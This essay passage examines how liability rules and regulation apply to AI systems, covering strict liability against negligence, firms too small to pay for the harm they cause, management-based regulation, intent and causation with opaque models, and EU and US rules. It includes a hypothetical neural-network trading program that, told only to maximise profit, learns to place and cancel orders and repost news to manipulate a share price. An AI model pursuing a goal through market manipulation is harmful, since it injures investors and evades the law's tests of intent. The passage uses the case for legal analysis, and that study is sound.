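Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives that the two rules create. Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The expected cost to everyone is

x + p(x)·h

Let x* be the amount of care that minimises this total. Under strict liability the company bears the whole total, so it chooses x* in its own interest. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the required care at x*. A company that spends x* pays nothing more. A company that spends less is liable for the harm and bears the whole total, which is at least x* + p(x*)·h and therefore more than x*, so the company again chooses x*.

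Strict liability and negligence can lead a company to do different amounts of the same activity. Suppose each delivery by robot is worth 2.50 euros to the company. Careful driving costs 1 euro per trip and still leaves an expected harm of 2 euros. The total cost is 3 euros, so the company should not make the trip. Under strict liability it would have to pay all 3 euros, so it won't. Under negligence a careful company pays only the 1 euro, so it sends the robot out. Courts judge how carefully a company does something but rarely whether it does too much of it, because they would struggle to work out the right amount.

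Strict liability also encourages care that a court can't see. In Shavell's example, no court can establish afterwards how often a driver checked her rear-view mirror, so checking it can't be part of the required care, but a driver who must pay for every accident has a reason to look anyway. In AI development, a court can read the record of a failed test but can hardly tell how seriously the engineers took the failure before dismissing it.

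To isolate these effects, Shavell left out factors such as attitudes to risk, the cost of running the courts and how the rules distribute wealth. He also assumed that courts know the right level of care, but with a new technology they may not. If they set the level too low, companies have no reason under negligence to take more care. Under strict liability, victims who could also prevent accidents have no reason to be careful if they are fully compensated. Courts can correct this by refusing compensation to careless victims.

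In practice, negligence is the dominant rule. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, reports that courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that the second condition is a mistake. Under that condition, an autonomous system used by only one company might qualify for strict liability, but if every company adopted it, it would no longer qualify, even though the total harm would grow.

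### When the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

Liability for results works only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an AI developer runs a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing 1 billion dollars of harm, and a precaution costing 2 million dollars would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The developer should take the precaution, because it would reduce the expected harm from 10 million to 5 million dollars, a saving greater than its cost.

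But if the developer has only 100 million dollars in assets, it can't lose more than that. The precaution then reduces its expected payment from 1 million to 0.5 million dollars. Since the precaution costs 2 million dollars and saves the developer only half a million, the developer doesn't take it.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) finds that the problem is milder for firms in this position under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the chance that the developer will have to pay damages, whereas under negligence a developer that takes the required precaution doesn't have to pay them. The table gives the developer's expected cost, in millions of dollars, including the cost of the precaution.

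| Developer's assets | Strict liability, no precaution | Strict liability, with precaution | Negligence, no precaution | Negligence, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| 300 million | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 million | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |

The largest developer takes the precaution under either rule, the middle one takes it only under negligence, and the smallest takes it under neither. Under strict liability, the precaution pays if 0.5 per cent of the developer's assets exceeds 2 million dollars, so the developer needs assets of more than 400 million. Under negligence, the figure is 1 per cent, so it needs more than 200 million. This advantage of negligence depends on the court knowing that the precaution was required.

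Developers with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for this system would cost at least 10 million dollars at a fair price, while the smallest developer would lose only 1 million on average without insurance. Nine-tenths of the premium would therefore protect the victims rather than the developer.

A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution, it can lower the premium from 10 million to 5 million dollars, and the developer will spend 2 million to get the discount. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the developer gains nothing by taking the precaution. Shavell notes that insurers can verify safety devices more easily than behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. An insurer could likewise confirm that payment software enforces a cap,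 but would find it harder to judge whether a developer's staff feel free to delay a launch. Compulsory insurance therefore ensures that there is money to pay for the harm, but someone still has to observe the developer's conduct.

Companies also escape liability when victims don't sue. If a retailer wrongly refuses 100 claims of 40 euros a month, it keeps 4,000 euros, and has to return only 200 if one customer in twenty goes to court and wins. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and administrative costs. For the most capable AI systems, these factors conflict. A developer usually knows more than a regulator about what its model can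 do, which favours liability, but it might cause more harm than it could pay for, which favours regulation.

### Prescribing means, results or management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. The first prescribes means, for example by requiring a person to approve every refund above 50 euros. The second prescribes results, for example by requiring a retailer to refuse no more than 1 per cent of valid claims. The third prescribes management. The firm must work out for itself how its system could do harm, plan how to prevent it and, under most such rules, carry out the plan and keep records.

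Which kind fits depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure the results and on how similar the firms are.

| | Firms are similar and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Prescribed means or prescribed results | Prescribed results |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Prescribed means | Prescribed management |

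Coglianese and Lazer's table resembles Ouchi's, with a regulator in place of the manager. Both depend on whether results can be measured. Ouchi's other condition was that someone knows the right steps, whereas theirs is that the same steps would suit every firm, now and in a few years. Even when each firm knows the right steps for its own plant, a regulator may be unable to write them into one rule.

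Food safety shows how a regulator can end up in the bottom right-hand cell. American meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which can't detect microbes. Laboratory tests can, but perishable food sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. Factories also differ too much for one list of equipment to suit them all. Regulators therefore required each firm to identify the points in its process where it could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach.

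AI systems often have the same features: serious failures are rare or appear late, companies use the same model for very different work, and developers replace their models every few months. But a regulator can treat parts of the problem differently. It could leave a bank to plan how its AI agent will handle unusual requests and still require a simple measure, such as a log of every payment.

A management rule has to require planning as well as repairs. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm thinks that studying its operations has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a way to save 1 million dollars. The study is worth 100,000 dollars on average, so the firm will pay up to that much for it. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend 2 million dollars on it. The firm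 would then lose 100,000 dollars on average, plus the cost of the study, so it prefers not to do the study. An AI developer has a similar reason not to test for dangerous abilities if it must fix whatever it finds but isn't required to test.

Requiring firms to plan is sometimes enough to change what they do. Massachusetts required firms that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but did not require them to follow their plans. In one study, about 80 per cent of surveyed facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. They presumably chose projects that also saved money, so the result gives little reason to expect that a planning requirement would lead firms to adopt safety measures that only cost money.

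### Intent, foreseeability and causation

Opacity causes more difficulties for legal tests of what someone intended, foresaw or caused than for rules about outputs or records. Bathaee imagines a neural-network trading program whose designer told it only to maximise profit. The program learns to place orders and quickly withdraw them, and to repost news articles before and after it trades. A share price collapses and the program makes money. Under American law, a claim of market manipulation requires proof that someone meant to distort prices, but the designer can truthfully say that he asked only for profit.

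Older trading software left better evidence of intent. Bathaee cites the first American criminal conviction for using such software for "spoofing", or placing orders one intends to cancel. The programmer testified that the trader had asked for programs that acted like a decoy. An instruction to maximise profit gives a court no such evidence. In die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated most when they could set a machine a broad goal and leave the method to it, which suggests that the problem is more than a lack of evidence. If the law punishes only intended wrongs, it gives people another reason to delegate in this way.

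Foreseeability also limits liability in negligence, since courts generally don't make people pay for harm that no reasonable person could have anticipated. Bathaee argues that if even the creator of an opaque system can't foresee what it will do, nobody can, so the test fails. But a kind of harm can be foreseeable even when the particular act that causes it isn't. The designer couldn't have foreseen which article the program would repost, but he gave it a working Twitter account and could have foreseen that it might post something false.

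People who use AI, as well as those it harms, can have trouble proving causation. Bathaee describes an investor whose AI system bought shares in a company that had lied about a research project. To win a fraud claim, the investor must show that it relied on the lie. But the system may have received the false information and given it no weight, and unlike a human fund manager, it can't testify about what it relied on.

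An expert could run the system again with and without the false statement and compare the results, but only if the investor had kept a copy of the system as it was at the time. The lack of a copy may be a bigger obstacle than the system's opacity. A company that rents its model can't keep a copy, so the developer would have to preserve the old version.

### Proposals for AI

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin responded to the problem of intent in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They regard AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions. If liability depended on intention, using such a program could protect people from liability. They therefore want the law to hold the people and organisations behind the program to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. The trading program's designer would then have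 to show that he had taken reasonable steps to prevent manipulation, whatever he intended.

Under this proposal, a court does not have to find a mental state in the machine, but it must still decide how much care is reasonable. Setting aside intent also has a drawback, because the law usually reserves its harshest penalties for people who meant to do harm. A designer who secretly hoped that his program would manipulate prices is worse than a careless one, and a court that finds evidence of this should still be able to treat him more harshly.

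Bathaee proposes a sliding scale of liability that depends on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. If people supervise a transparent system, the existing tests of intent and causation can remain. If they supervise an opaque one, the court should consider whether they were justified in relying on it. If a transparent system acts alone, its user should be liable for negligent testing or supervision, as an employer is. If an opaque system acts alone, the user or creator should bear the risk broadly, which amounts to strict liability in dangerous settings.

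For that last case, Bathaee would ask whether harm was a conceivable result of letting an opaque system act alone, instead of whether the particular harm was foreseeable. Almost any harm is conceivable, so this test would make foreseeability nearly meaningless. Asking about reasonable precautions would be more useful, as in the case of the customer with the toaster's name.

Bathaee also opposes strict liability for all AI. He thinks it makes sense only if a creator can anticipate the harmful effects and adjust the program, and he fears that it would drive small firms out of the market. His concern about small firms is reasonable, but in his first objection he overlooks what Shavell showed about activity. Even if a company can't predict its system's mistakes, strict liability gives it a reason to use the system less, reduce the system's powers or keep it away from dangerous work.

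Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, prefers negligence and tries to say what care should consist of. He starts from the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person is negligent if

B < P·L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. The formula needs careful reading, because P·L should be the harm that the precaution prevents and not the whole expected harm. If the precaution in the earlier example cost 6 million dollars, that would be less than the total expected harm of 10 million but more than the 5 million it saves, so leaving it out would not be negligent.

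Htin says that the formula stops working when nobody can take a precaution, because B then approaches infinity. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, for example, a doctor can't check its findings by looking at the same scan. But the hospital could take other precautions, such as comparing the tool's past findings with biopsies or using it only to decide who needs further tests, and a court could ask whether it had taken them.

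He proposes duties for both deployers and developers. A deployer should design the work so that a person can oversee the system effectively, for example by requiring a judge to write down her own reasoning before she sees a risk score. It should also train the overseer on the system's failures as well as its normal operation. Having a person present would not be enough to count as care. This matters because an overseer without real influence can end up taking the blame. A developer should show that its system is robust. If the system causes harm that nobody can explain, the court should presume negligence unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

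Htin's third duty, shared by both parties, is to monitor the system in use and report serious failures to a central database. Once such a failure is on record, other companies can no longer call it unforeseeable. If another retailer's AI agent then closed an account because of a customer's surname, that retailer would have no excuse, even if it had never seen such a case itself.

### What current rules control

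The EU's AI Act mostly requires organisations to manage risks, though it also prescribes some of the means. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must manage the system's risks throughout its life and test it against measures chosen in advance. The provider must also build the system to record events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

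These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act doesn't require anyone to control a model's internal processing. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A personnel manager could do this with a good record of the system's errors and a working stop button. Someone harmed by certain decisions of a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The company could give this explanation without tracing the decision through the model's weights.

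The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is closer to outcome control. It will apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product kills or injures someone, or damages private property or data, the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, which means it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The directive would cover a kitchen fire caused by a kettle whose software let it overheat, but not a wrongly refused refund, because the customer has lost only money.

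The directive also makes it easier for victims to bring claims about opaque products. If a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. According to Htin, there is also a presumption that the product caused the harm when technical complexity makes causation too difficult to explain. For this presumption, the directive also requires the victim to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite.

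A manufacturer may still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. The defence could become important for AI, because a developer might argue that nobody can read a model's weights well enough to find a dangerous tendency. That argument should fail if ordinary testing would have revealed the tendency in the model's conduct.

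Victims who sue for negligence get less help. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so victims still rely on national law to show that a careless decision caused what the system did.

American states have chosen other methods. Illinois SB 315 uses audits, which can cover a company's tests, records and decisions but don't give anyone control over what a model computes. Texas, according to Htin, protects developers from liability if they comply with the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, or another nationally recognised framework. This gives developers a clear target, but a company could meet a general standard and still neglect a danger specific to its own system.

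Another of Htin's proposals comes closest to a rule about internal processing. He would treat it as a breach of duty to use an opaque system for high-stakes decisions unless the system displays how uncertain it is and which data it relied on most. This would require information about the processing but not control of it, and the display might be misleading. Bathaee opposes any legal minimum of transparency because it could in effect ban systems that can't meet it. A ban may be right for some uses, especially where a readable model works equally well.

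### Paperwork without control

Rules about how organisations manage AI can lead them to produce records without making their systems safer. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that more regulation of AI may even leave organisations with less control. A bank that uses AI for lending might divide the work among technical, legal, compliance and data teams, each with its own procedures. It may also set up an ethics committee that has no power to stop anything, and depend on a supplier whose model it can't inspect. Everyone involved then has documents to complete, but it is unclear who has the authority to switch the system off.

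Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. Testing it would be difficult because banks with complicated AI systems probably have both more committees and less control than other banks. A correlation between the two would therefore not show that the committees had caused the loss of control.

Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of these inspections, the production line the inspectors had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the records. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that didn't comply.

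The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans. Similarly, a regulator that checks whether a company followed its own AI safety plan may find full compliance with a plan that overlooks the main danger.

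Outside auditors can add expertise, but the firms they inspect often choose and pay them. Coglianese and Lazer expect this to make auditors at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. The regulator then has to check the auditor as well as the firm. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can yield good results, but that the results are not large or reliable enough for these strategies to be the main form of environmental protection.

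The Department of Agriculture also tested meat for *E. coli* and salmonella. These tests could show that a plan wasn't working, but they could not replace the plans, because they covered only a few samples and the results could arrive too late. A regulator of AI could do something similar by sending a bank, without warning, fictitious loan applications that differ in one detail and comparing the decisions. It could also ask the bank's named overseer to stop the system while an inspector watches. If the overseer first has to find out whom to call, the bank doesn't have the control that its paperwork describes.
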